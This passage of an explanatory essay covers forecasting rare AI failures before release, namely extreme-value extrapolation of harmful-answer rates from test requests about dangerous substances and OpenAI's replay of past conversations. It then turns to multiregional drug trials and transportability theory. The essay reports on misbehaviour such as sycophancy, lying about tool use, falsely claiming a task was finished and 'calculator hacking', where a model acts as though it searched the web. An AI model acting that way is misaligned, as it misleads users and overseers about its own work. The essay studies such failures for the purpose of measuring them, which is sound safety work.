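Next, the researchers look at the extreme quantiles, the elicitation probabilities that only a small share of requests reach. In a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is roughly the level that one request in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level for one in 1,000. A release with 100,000 requests will probably contain one at the one-in-100,000 level. The test was too small to include such a request, so they have to extrapolate.

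For this they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast a release of n requests, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

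As an invented example, suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent halves from −6 to −3 with a tenfold increase in requests, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase. One request in 10,000 should therefore reach 10^−1.5, or about 3 per cent, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−0.75, or about 18 per cent. The most dangerous request in a test of 1,000 would produce a harmful answer only about once in 1,000 tries, but a release that receives 100,000 requests will probably include one that produces a harmful answer almost one time in five.

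To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and checked them against a much larger part. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases.

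Across all the sizes tested, this figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or about 250, for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the rest must have been off by much more than 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases and the simpler one in 72 per cent, which matters because an underestimate could persuade a company to launch.

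The method assumes that the test requests and the later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small beta test. A limited-market pilot could also supply them, and its conversations might be more useful for forecasting failures than as a clean record. But Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the two sets of requests differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model after its release. The largest release they simulated was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from a million conversations to a billion is the same ratio, but it involves forecasting much rarer failures. Someone also has to choose in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method would have predicted ChatGPT's sycophancy only if OpenAI had thought to measure it.

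Researchers have since worked on both extrapolating and measuring small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test on 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, in which estimates from 30 per cent of the paraphrases gave a reliable forecast of the worst risk among the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to AI agents and describes training them so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

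Measuring the probabilities themselves is slow. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), simple repeated sampling is impractical for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) speed up the measurement by periodically shifting sampling effort to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. These techniques need the model and some computing power, but no additional users.

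### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company with a popular chatbot can also test a new model on what users said to the old one. OpenAI published a method for this, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way and compare the rate with the forecast.

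The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

For changes of at least 1.5-fold in categories of forbidden content, the simulation correctly predicted whether the problem would get better or worse in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had tripped up earlier models, was right in seven (54 per cent). Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where none of the models had failed on any of the prompts, so the test gave no direction. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with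 the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16. Difficult prompts have a different purpose, and OpenAI notes in the system card for a later model, GPT-5.6, that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. It was closer in 11 categories out of 20, and its average score was slightly worse. The likely reason is that many rates hardly changed, so that "same as last time" was a strong forecast. Among the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in eight. This is what a company most needs from a forecast, but nobody knows before the launch which categories will change. (The team improved its method after GPT-5.4 came out and redid the forecasts before looking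 at the results. The original forecasts also failed to beat the previous rates.)

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Assuming no change would have given 11, about a third of the real figure. However, simulation can reveal a fault even when it misjudges how common the fault will be. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that launch.

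Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model ran and how its tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But tools are a serious obstacle to simulating agents, because a simulated agent shouldn't make real purchases, such as plane tickets. In a separate study of coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had the original conversation, the code and past tool results, a grader could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

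Unlike a pilot, a replay doesn't expose users to the new model's mistakes. It can also use conversations from every market where the old product is in use, including the target market. But it leaves out how users would have responded to the new model's replies or acted on them. A new product, such as an agent that makes phone calls, has no old conversations to replay.

Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but would occur about 100 times in a billion.

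### Conversations from another time and place

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how much accuracy such forecasts lose when the conversations behind them come from a different group of people. They replaced OpenAI's recent data with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had received free access to older versions of ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Many of the conversations are very short, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

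Williams and colleagues report that, for three models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old. It was much larger for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. In the wider analysis by Sheahan and Carroll, errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. People in 2023 seldom asked a chatbot to carry out a long task, so their conversations are a poor guide to how agents will behave, and most of the products that companies now pilot country by country are agents.

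Williams and colleagues also found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the model's hidden instructions may explain some of this variation. Even so, a two-week pilot, such as the free trial of Gemini Tasks in six countries, could easily fall in a period when misbehaviour is unusually rare.

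WildChat is older than current traffic and its contributors joined in a different way, but these are not differences between countries. Neither OpenAI's three publications on the method nor Jones and colleagues give results by country or language. An average error of 1.75-fold could therefore combine close forecasts for English with poor ones for Hindi. OpenAI could check this by forecasting the rates in one country from conversations in another, and it presumably has the traffic to do so.

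## How multiregional drug trials handle differences between regions

Drug regulators usually ask how patients in their own country fared before accepting an average of this kind. A drug that works in Ohio may work less well in Osaka if patients there weigh less, break the drug down more slowly or take other medicines with it. Companies used to repeat the trials in the regulator's country, which was expensive and made patients wait. Over about twenty years, regulators moved towards having companies run one trial in many regions and plan from the start to compare the regions.

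### From repeated trials to a shared one

In 1998 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules, published a guideline called E5. It allowed a company to use foreign results in a new country if a bridging study supported them. A bridging study is a smaller trial in the new country that checks whether the drug works there much as it did abroad, often by comparing several doses. *Sample Size Considerations for Japanese Patients in a Multi-Regional Trial* (Quan, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) reports that the share of new drugs that Japan approved on this basis rose from 3.2 per cent in 1999 to 25 per cent in 2003.

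Bridging saved work but not much time, because companies often began the bridging study only after another country had approved the drug. For 100 leading products, the average time from the first approval anywhere in the world to launch was 1,417 days in Japan and 505 in the United States. There was also no agreed statistical standard for calling two populations similar, so the Japanese regulator decided whether they were similar drug by drug.

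Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, in *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007), tried to end this "drug lag" by bringing Japanese patients into global trials early. According to *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials*, the idea of a single trial had first come up in the eleventh of ICH's questions and answers on E5. ICH later made it the subject of a full guideline, E17, available as the European Medicines Agency's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials E17* (2017). The guideline defines a multiregional clinical trial as one conducted in more than one region under a single protocol, the written plan that sets who may take part, what they receive and how the researchers measure success.

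If a company finishes a trial abroad and then repeats the same protocol on a small group in Japan, Japan's health ministry generally treats the two as separate trials rather than as one multiregional trial. It expects the Japanese trial to be a bridging study with enough patients for a statistical comparison.

### Region as a stand-in for other things

E17 divides the causes of regional differences into intrinsic factors, such as genes, age, body weight and severity of disease, and extrinsic ones, such as diet, medical practice and access to healthcare. Any of these can be an effect modifier, and region usually matters only as a proxy for them.

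Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by two points in mild cases and six in severe ones, wherever the patient lives. In a region where three-quarters of patients have mild disease and the rest have severe disease, the average benefit is three points (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6). In a region where three-quarters have severe disease, it is five points. The regional results differ even though the drug has the same effect on any two patients who are equally ill. A company can discover this afterwards only if it recorded severity. E17 therefore recommends that companies identify the factors likely to change a drug's effect while planning the trial, and collect data on them throughout.

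Knowing the modifiers also allows a company to pool patients. It can pool whole regions that are alike in the relevant ways, as companies often do with Canada and the United States because doctors there practise similarly. It can also pool patients from several regions who share a modifier. *Basic Considerations for Data Pooling Strategy in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCTs)* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a country whose people are relatively light, which light patients from every region can together represent better than its own few participants could. The company has to specify the pools in advance, because someone who had seen the results could regroup the countries to hide one country's inconvenient result in a larger average.

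Song and colleagues, who write about Chinese practice, recommend collecting candidate modifiers from the medical literature, disease databases and local doctors, then testing them against early trials and models of how patients respond to different doses. They say this is extremely challenging and that some modifiers are discovered only after the main trial. When companies can't find the modifiers, they group populations by geography instead. For example, they pool East Asia, provided its populations don't differ significantly.

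Nearly a decade after the ICH E17 guideline, regulators and companies still disagree about how to handle differences between regions. *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia* describes uptake as slower than both had hoped, partly because the guideline offers only basic principles and people interpret them differently. Zhu and Hou, in *Advancing the Implementation of ICH E17*, cite surveys by the European and Japanese industry associations in which unclear definitions of pooling were a major complaint. According to *Consistency Assessment of Regional Treatment Effect for Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2026), none of the procedures a company can specify in advance for comparing regions explicitly allows for different mixes of effect modifiers. A region with mostly mild cases could then look inconsistent because of that mix alone, which should not worry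 its regulator. The paper proposes an extra step to adjust for this, and the theory of transportability treats such adjustments more generally.

### Dividing the patients among regions

E17 lists five ways to divide a trial's patients among regions. Proportional allocation follows the size of each region and how common the disease is there. Recruitment is fast, but small regions may end up with almost no patients. Equal allocation is best for detecting differences between regions, but it can be very slow where patients are scarce. A company can also enrol enough patients in each region to get a statistically significant result there, which is close to running separate trials. It can set a fixed minimum per region, or enrol enough patients in a region to show that the drug keeps a chosen proportion of its overall benefit there. The guideline recommends a balance between proportional and equal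 allocation and warns against letting any region dominate.

Proportional allocation depends on which patients are counted. Zhu and Hou work through a hypothetical cancer drug that is suitable only for tumours with a certain mutation. East Asia has 1.18 million of the world's 2.6 million patients with this cancer, or 45 per cent. But only 3 per cent of East Asian tumours have the mutation, compared with 16 per cent in North America and Europe, so East Asia has only about 17 per cent of the people who could take the drug. The plan gives the region roughly 20 per cent of the trial places. At least half of those go to China, so that the Chinese regulator doesn't have to rely almost entirely on Japanese and Korean patients.

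In China, companies sometimes just reserve 10 to 20 per cent of a trial's places for Chinese patients. Song and colleagues call this convenient but possibly too subjective. Japan has a more principled rule, and its arithmetic shows how little can be learned from a small regional sample.

### The Japanese consistency criterion

Let D be the difference in outcome between patients on the drug and patients on placebo. The Japanese ministry's first suggested method is to enrol enough Japanese patients that

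Pr(D_Japan / D_all > π) ≥ 0.8

where π is generally 0.5 or more. With π = 0.5, the observed benefit in Japan has to be more than half the observed benefit in the whole trial, and the trial should have at least an 80 per cent chance of producing such a result.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 6 points everywhere, and the trial is large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The true effect is then 3.24 times the standard error of the overall result, so the standard error is 1.85 points. If a tenth of the patients are Japanese, the standard error for Japan alone is √10 times larger, or about 5.9 points. The Japanese estimate has to exceed roughly 3 points, and with a standard error that large it will often fall short, even though the drug works equally well in Japan.

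For the exact chance, let f be the Japanese share and V the variance of the overall result. The Japanese result has variance V/f, and its covariance with the overall result is V, because the Japanese patients are part of the whole. The quantity D_Japan − πD_all then has variance V(1/f − 2π + π²), and it is positive with probability

Φ[3.24(1 − π) / √(1/f − 2π + π²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With f = 0.1 and π = 0.5, this is Φ(0.53), or 70 per cent. A drug that works equally well everywhere fails the Japanese criterion three times in ten.

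The same method gives the chance that a drug with no effect at all in Japan passes, provided it works as expected elsewhere:

| Japanese share of patients | Passes if the drug works equally in Japan | Passes if it does nothing in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 36% |
| 10% | 70% | 32% |
| 20% | 78% | 26% |
| 30% | 84% | 24% |

If Japan's share of the trial is 10 per cent, a drug that is useless there is only 2.3 times as likely to fail as a good one, and a pass only about halves the odds that the drug is useless there. By the formula of Quan and colleagues, a drug that works equally well in Japan needs a share of about 22 per cent to pass 80 per cent of the time. That is close to the ministry's rough figure of 20 per cent, but not every country can have so large a share of a trial. These calculations also assume that the true effect is the same everywhere. If it varies, the size of the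 whole trial depends on how the company divides it among regions, and *Consistency assessment and regional sample size calculation for MRCTs* (2025) explains that the two have to be calculated together.

Japan's regulator can approve a drug despite a poor result among Japanese patients. *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials* covers 165 approvals of cancer drugs in Japan. In 13 of them (7.9 per cent), the Japanese patients did worse on the new drug than on the comparison treatment by the trial's main measure. The regulator questioned the companies in detail about the reasons, and many replied with further analyses. As the table above shows, some contrary results were bound to occur by chance, so approving the drugs may well have been right. But explanations found afterwards are weak evidence, because a company can usually find one once it has seen the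 results.

### Investigating a difference

E17 defines consistency as the absence of clinically relevant differences between regions, which is a medical judgement and not the outcome of one test. The standard interaction test, which checks whether a drug's effect varies by region, often has very little power. When a relevant difference appears, analysts first examine the factors they named in advance. They then check whether other factors known to affect the course of the disease are distributed differently among the regions. If these factors don't explain the difference, they turn to further analyses and to evidence from outside the trial.

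Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline*, arguing that the whole evaluation should be descriptive, with several criteria and no formal hypothesis test of consistency. They would ask whether the difference is large enough to matter to patients, whether it is biologically plausible, whether other outcomes in the same trial show a similar difference, and whether similar trials found one too. This is reasonable when regional samples are so small. But it leaves a lot of room for argument, and the group includes employees of several drug companies, which generally want a regional difference to turn out to be harmless. Fixing the questions and the relevant size of difference before the trial would limit that room, although a small sample still could not settle much.

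### Safety data

Companies usually make a trial large enough to measure the drug's main effect, but a few hundred patients from one region are too few to rule out uncommon harms. E17's safety advice is therefore mostly about collecting and sharing reports. Every region should use the same training and the same methods for collecting them. Important safety findings must reach investigators and ethics committees promptly, and stricter local deadlines still apply. For long trials or those with particular safety concerns, the guideline suggests a central, independent monitoring committee with members from the participating regions.

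Uniform methods matter because people in some regions report certain side effects more readily than people in others, so a low count may reflect local reporting habits rather than a safer drug. Long and colleagues recommend comparing regions by the difference between the drug and control groups as well as by the raw number of reactions, and correcting for how long patients took the drug. They advise against testing for regional differences in safety after the trial unless the company planned the tests in advance. Song and colleagues add that the factors that change a drug's harms may differ from those that change its benefits, so a pool that suits the study of one may not suit the other.

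Regulators also have to decide whether a population needs its own safety study before it joins a global trial. In 2007 Japan's health ministry generally wanted data on how Japanese people tolerated a single dose. The ministry's *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japanese* (2023) made a separate early study unnecessary unless the existing data leave doubt about safety. The ministry changed its position because it worried that Japan would miss trials of new drugs altogether. The ministry still calls for more caution with drugs that often cause serious reactions and have a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose, as many cancer drugs do.

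### PLATO

The PLATO trial compared a new anti-clotting drug, ticagrelor, with an older one, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a closely related condition. Within a year, 9.8 per cent of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7 per cent on clopidogrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes, according to *A new paradigm shift in antithrombotic therapy*. The hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of these events on ticagrelor divided by the rate on clopidogrel, was 0.84.

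*The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program* reports the opposite result in the United States, with rates of 11.9 per cent on ticagrelor and 9.5 per cent on clopidogrel. North America supplied 1,814 patients, about a tenth of the trial. The interaction between treatment and region had a P value of 0.045, so if the drug worked equally well everywhere, a regional difference at least this large would arise by chance a little less than one time in 20.

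*Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region* (Mahaffey, 2011) reports the findings of two groups of statisticians who independently looked for the cause of the gap. They ruled out systematic errors in how the trial was run. Of the 37 patient characteristics and other treatments they examined, only aspirin dose explained much of the gap. In the United States, 53.6 per cent of patients took at least 300 milligrams a day, compared with 1.7 per cent elsewhere. The hazard ratio was 1.62 among Americans on these high doses and 0.73 among those on 100 milligrams or less.

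Aspirin dose is a plausible extrinsic factor, and it seemed to make a difference outside the United States too. But a search through 37 factors has a fair chance of finding one that fits by luck. Patients were not randomly assigned to aspirin doses, so those on high doses may have differed in other ways. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two American hazard ratios, 0.99 to 2.64 and 0.40 to 1.33, both include 1, the value that indicates no difference between the drugs. Mahaffey also reports a 32 per cent probability that at least one of the trial's four regions would favour clopidogrel. PLATO would therefore have had only about a 68 per cent chance of passing the Japanese ministry's second suggested method, which calls for at least an 80 per cent probability that every region shows some benefit.

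Without waiting for certainty, the American regulator put its strongest type of warning on ticagrelor, against combining it with more than 100 milligrams of aspirin a day, according to *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups*. Later trials haven't settled the question. Ticagrelor and clopidogrel did about equally well in a Canadian trial called TC4, but its main analysis used PLATO's North American results as a starting point, so it is not independent evidence. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* lists this among the trial's limitations. PHILO, a trial of 801 patients in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, favoured clopidogrel with a hazard ratio of 1.47, but the confidence interval, 0.88 to 2.44, was too wide to show which drug was better. Japanese doctors nevertheless use ticagrelor only when the alternatives are unsuitable or unavailable,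 according to *Antithrombotic Strategy for Patients with Acute Coronary Syndrome*.

### TOPCAT

TOPCAT tested spironolactone against placebo in 3,445 patients with a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. The main outcome combined cardiovascular death, cardiac arrest and hospital treatment for heart failure. *Detection and Management of Geographic Disparities in the TOPCAT Trial* reports a hazard ratio of 0.89 for the whole trial, which was not statistically significant. The ratio was 0.82 in North and South America, a significant benefit, and 1.10 in Russia and Georgia, which had 49 per cent of the patients.

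The interaction had a P value of 0.12, which was weaker evidence of a regional difference than in PLATO, but almost everything else about the trial strengthened the case for one. For every 100 patients on placebo followed for a year, there were 12.6 events in the Americas but only 2.3 in Russia and Georgia. Patients in Russia and Georgia died at about the rate of the general population, which is odd for people with heart failure. Most had qualified for the trial because of a recent hospital stay that a doctor had attributed to heart failure, rather than because of a blood test. Blood tests that became available later suggested that the disease was mild or absent.

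Many patients may not have taken the drug either. The trial's records showed excellent compliance in Russia and Georgia, where only 7.3 per cent of patients had stopped treatment by the eighth month, compared with 21.7 per cent in the Americas. But in *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues tested a subgroup of patients assigned to spironolactone for canrenone, which the body makes from the drug. They found none in 30 per cent of the Russian participants, compared with 3 per cent of those from the United States and Canada. The regional difference is therefore most likely due to a fault in how some sites ran the trial, and it would be a mistake to conclude that spironolactone doesn't work in Russians.

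The trial's safety board noticed the low event rates during recruitment and recommended enrolling more patients in North America, but by then Russia and Georgia had already contributed a large number. The American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities* (2016) reports the investigators' lesson that one or two regions should not dominate recruitment at any stage, and that someone should monitor patients' characteristics as they join.

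The results on harm are the most relevant to a company's pilot. Spironolactone can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. In the Americas, 25.2 per cent of patients on the drug had high potassium, compared with 8.9 per cent on placebo. In Russia and Georgia the figures were 11.8 and 9.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A trial in those two countries alone would have made the drug look almost harmless, probably in part because many patients there weren't taking it.

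### What carries over to AI pilots

A limited-market pilot is more like the foreign data that drug companies used to bring to Japan than like a multiregional trial, because the company has results from one place and wants to use them in another. Under E5, a drug company in that position would have run a bridging study. Google announced no such study before it extended Gemini Tasks beyond its first six countries.

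Several of E17's methods need little change to work for AI pilots. The company in the earlier appointment-agent example could plan to record whether clinics send users text reminders, and group countries by that instead of by continent. It could also collect fault reports the same way everywhere, count faults per call rather than per user, and keep a single large market from dominating the average. TOPCAT's worst problem should be easier to avoid, because the company's own logs show who used the feature, whereas de Denus and colleagues needed blood samples to tell who had taken the drug. Pilots also tend to have far more users than drug trials have patients, which makes regional differences in common faults easier to detect.

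The missing comparison group is a more serious obstacle. D in the Japanese criterion is the difference in outcomes between people who got the drug and people who didn't, so it can't be calculated if everyone in a pilot market gets the product. In TOPCAT, patients assigned to spironolactone had 10.4 events per 100 patient-years in the Americas and 2.5 in Russia and Georgia. Without the placebo groups, the drug would have seemed to work four times as well in Russia and Georgia, where it apparently did nothing. A company that sees few missed appointments in its pilot market could make the same mistake if people there seldom missed appointments before the agent arrived. It could avoid this by temporarily withholding the feature from a random group of users in each country, but few companies announce that they do this.

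Drug trials also depend on a fixed treatment. Patients in PLATO took 90 milligrams of ticagrelor twice a day, and the molecule stayed the same throughout the trial. Under E17, the dose should in principle be the same in every region, and the company has to justify any exceptions. Users of an AI agent choose how much to use it and for what, and the company may replace the model while they are using it, as OpenAI did with Dots. Long and colleagues warn that even when the drug stays the same, a region that joins a trial six months late can be hard to compare with the others if the benefit takes time to appear. When a country gets an AI product six months late, it often gets a different model too, so a difference in results could come from the country, the model or both.

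## Transportability: when a result can be carried to another population

Suppose a company avoids this confusion by keeping the model fixed, so that only the countries differ. It knows how often the product failed in the pilot market and wants to know how often it will fail in the target market. If it also knows how users in the two markets differ (the third premise of the argument from a pilot), it may be able to calculate the answer. The theory of transportability sets out when this calculation works.

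Two computer scientists, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, developed much of this theory. In *External Validity* (2014), they define transportability as a licence to apply causal effects learned in experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. They complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, meaning ways that carrying a result from one place to another could go wrong. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because naming a threat makes them look careful, while stating an assumption invites attack. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to write down the assumptions that, if true, would make a transfer valid.

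Formally, an effect is transportable if it can have only one value in the target population, given the experiment in the study population, observations from both populations, and the assumptions about how the two differ. If two values are compatible with all of these, the effect is not transportable, and a bigger experiment of the same kind won't help.

### Samples and other populations

A company that reads 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from its Indian users can estimate the failure rate among all its Indian users, with a sampling error that shrinks as it reads more. If it reads only conversations from users who agreed to share their data, the estimate may also be biased, because those users may differ from the rest. Statisticians call this sampling selection bias, and researchers can often correct it if they know how they drew the sample.

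Pearl and Bareinboim deal with differences between populations that exist regardless of the sampling method. A company could read every conversation in India, eliminating sampling error, and still not know the failure rate in Brazil.

Most pilots involve both problems because their users are volunteers or subscribers. The company has to reason from those users to the rest of the pilot market, and from there to the target market. Deaton and Cartwright say in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that even the first step needs an argument. "Estimates apply to the trial sample only," they write, adding that this is usually a selected sample and sometimes merely a convenient one.

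### The transport formula

In the simplest example that Pearl and Bareinboim give, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. They have measured the results separately for each age group. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is an age group, and an asterisk marks New York.

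- P*(y | do(x)) is the unknown quantity, the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there received the treatment. The expression do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome among people of age group z in the Los Angeles trial.
- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in age group z, which the researchers can look up without treating anybody.
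- Σ_z is an instruction to multiply these last two quantities for each age group and add up the results.

The answer is therefore an average of the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by that group's share of New York's population. Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim added a way to tell when it is correct.

People in an AI pilot usually choose to use the product, so the company observes P(y | x, z), the outcome among those who chose it, and not P(y | do(x), z). If confident people in every group adopt an agent first and also catch more of its errors, the pilot will make the product look safer than it would be for everyone. The formula also gives only the outcome with the product, so the company needs a comparison group to calculate the product's effect. The exception is faults that only the agent can cause, such as its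 reporting the wrong day for an appointment.

### Selection diagrams

The formula depends on the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in the two cities. Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from treatment to outcome, from age to outcome, and from age to treatment, since older people seek treatment more often. The researcher then adds a square labelled S wherever the two populations might differ, with an arrow to the variable concerned.

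One square points to age and stands for whatever makes New York's population older. The diagram has no square pointing to the outcome, which represents the crucial assumption that age and treatment affect the outcome in the same way in both cities. A researcher who suspects that New York's hospitals are worse has to add that square, and the formula no longer follows. A researcher who adds a square to every variable assumes that the two cities share no mechanism, which would make the Los Angeles trial useless for New York.

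Once the diagram is complete, researchers can use a set of algebraic rules called the do-calculus to work out whether the effect is transportable and which data they need to calculate it. If the rules yield no formula for the effect, none exists under the diagram's assumptions. But the rules can't show whether the squares are in the right places.

If a square marks the wrong variable as the source of a difference between populations, adjusting a result can be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose researchers in Los Angeles and New York recorded language skill but not age, and found that average skill differed between the cities. Skill tends to rise with age and has no influence of its own on treatment or outcome. If the difference arises because New Yorkers are older, the researchers should adjust the Los Angeles result. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers acquire the skills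 earlier, the result applies as it stands, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the data alone whether to adjust.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that judge people. If two explanations fit all the observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is right. A company in this position needs to find out people's ages rather than collect more conversations without them.

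The January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, contains a likely example of such a misleading stand-in. It estimated how many years of schooling someone would need to understand each user's prompts (Anthropic, 2026). Claude succeeded more often in American states where prompts required more schooling, but less often in countries where they did. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks, and the American pattern disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors. A company that used the American pattern to forecast success in other countries would have adjusted its forecasts in the wrong direction.

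A variable that the treatment changes needs different weights again. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a blood marker through which a drug affects a disease. If populations differ in how the drug changes the marker, the right weights can come from people in the target population who already take the drug. How carefully users check an agent's work is probably a variable of this kind, since people may trust an agent more after months of use. Before the launch, nobody in the target market has used the agent, so the company can't observe the weights and has to guess them from a similar product.

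### A language that was missing from the pilot

An invented example shows what reweighting can and cannot do. An agent makes a certain serious mistake once in 10,000 conversations in language A and six times in 10,000 in language B. The company knows these rates exactly, and they are the same in every country. The target market also has speakers of language C, which nobody used in the pilot.

| Language | Failures per 10,000 | Share of pilot | Share of target market |
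|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 30% |
| B | 6 | 10% | 50% |
| C | unknown | 0% | 20% |

In the pilot, the company sees 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 failures per 10,000 conversations. Let r be the failure rate in language C. By the transport formula, the rate in the target market is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × r = 3.3 + 0.2r

The company can already tell from reweighting that the failure rate in the target market is more than twice the pilot's, even if the agent never fails in language C, because more people there speak B. But it can't calculate the exact rate without knowing how often the agent fails in C. The overall rate is 3.5 failures per 10,000 conversations if C is as safe as A, 4.5 if it resembles B, and 13.3 if the agent fails 50 times in 10,000 conversations in C.

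This is a failure of overlap, the requirement that every relevant kind of user or request in the target market also appears in the pilot. Reweighting multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of the target market, but the pilot has no failure rate for language C. Running it for another year in the same two languages would not supply one. An analyst could drop C and scale up the other two shares until they add to 100 per cent, which gives 3.3 / 0.8, or about 4.1. That figure is correct for a launch in A and B only. Using it as a forecast for the whole country assumes that requests in C fail at the average rate of the other two, which is risky given the gaps researchers have measured between real languages.

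The company can still work out how much it needs to learn. If it will accept five failures per 10,000 in the target market, r must be below 8.5. By the rule of three, about 3,500 conversations in C without a failure would establish that. But if C is about as bad as B, a test of that size would have two failures on average and would have none only about one time in eight, so the company should plan a larger test. Paid testers could hold these conversations before the launch, or the company could replay old ones, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

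Overlap can also be too thin to be useful. Suppose 10,000 of the pilot's 100,000 conversations were in language B, and six of those went wrong. With so few failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate in B is wide, from 2.2 to 13.1 per 10,000. This uncertainty hardly matters in the pilot market, where B accounts for a tenth of conversations. In the target market B accounts for half, so the part of the forecast that comes from A and B could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8 per 10,000.

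Real markets differ in more than language, and each added difference multiplies the number of groups. Ten languages, five kinds of task and three levels of experience make 150 combinations. A pilot might include thousands of speakers of language B and thousands of payments, but no payments made in B.

### How much users differ between countries

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their chatbots are a rough public guide to the weights. India is the most useful country to look at, because companies so often choose it for early releases. Anthropic compared a week of Claude conversations there in November 2025 with the worldwide average:

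| | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 51.3% | 46% |
| Coursework | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Personal use | 27.8% | 34.7% |
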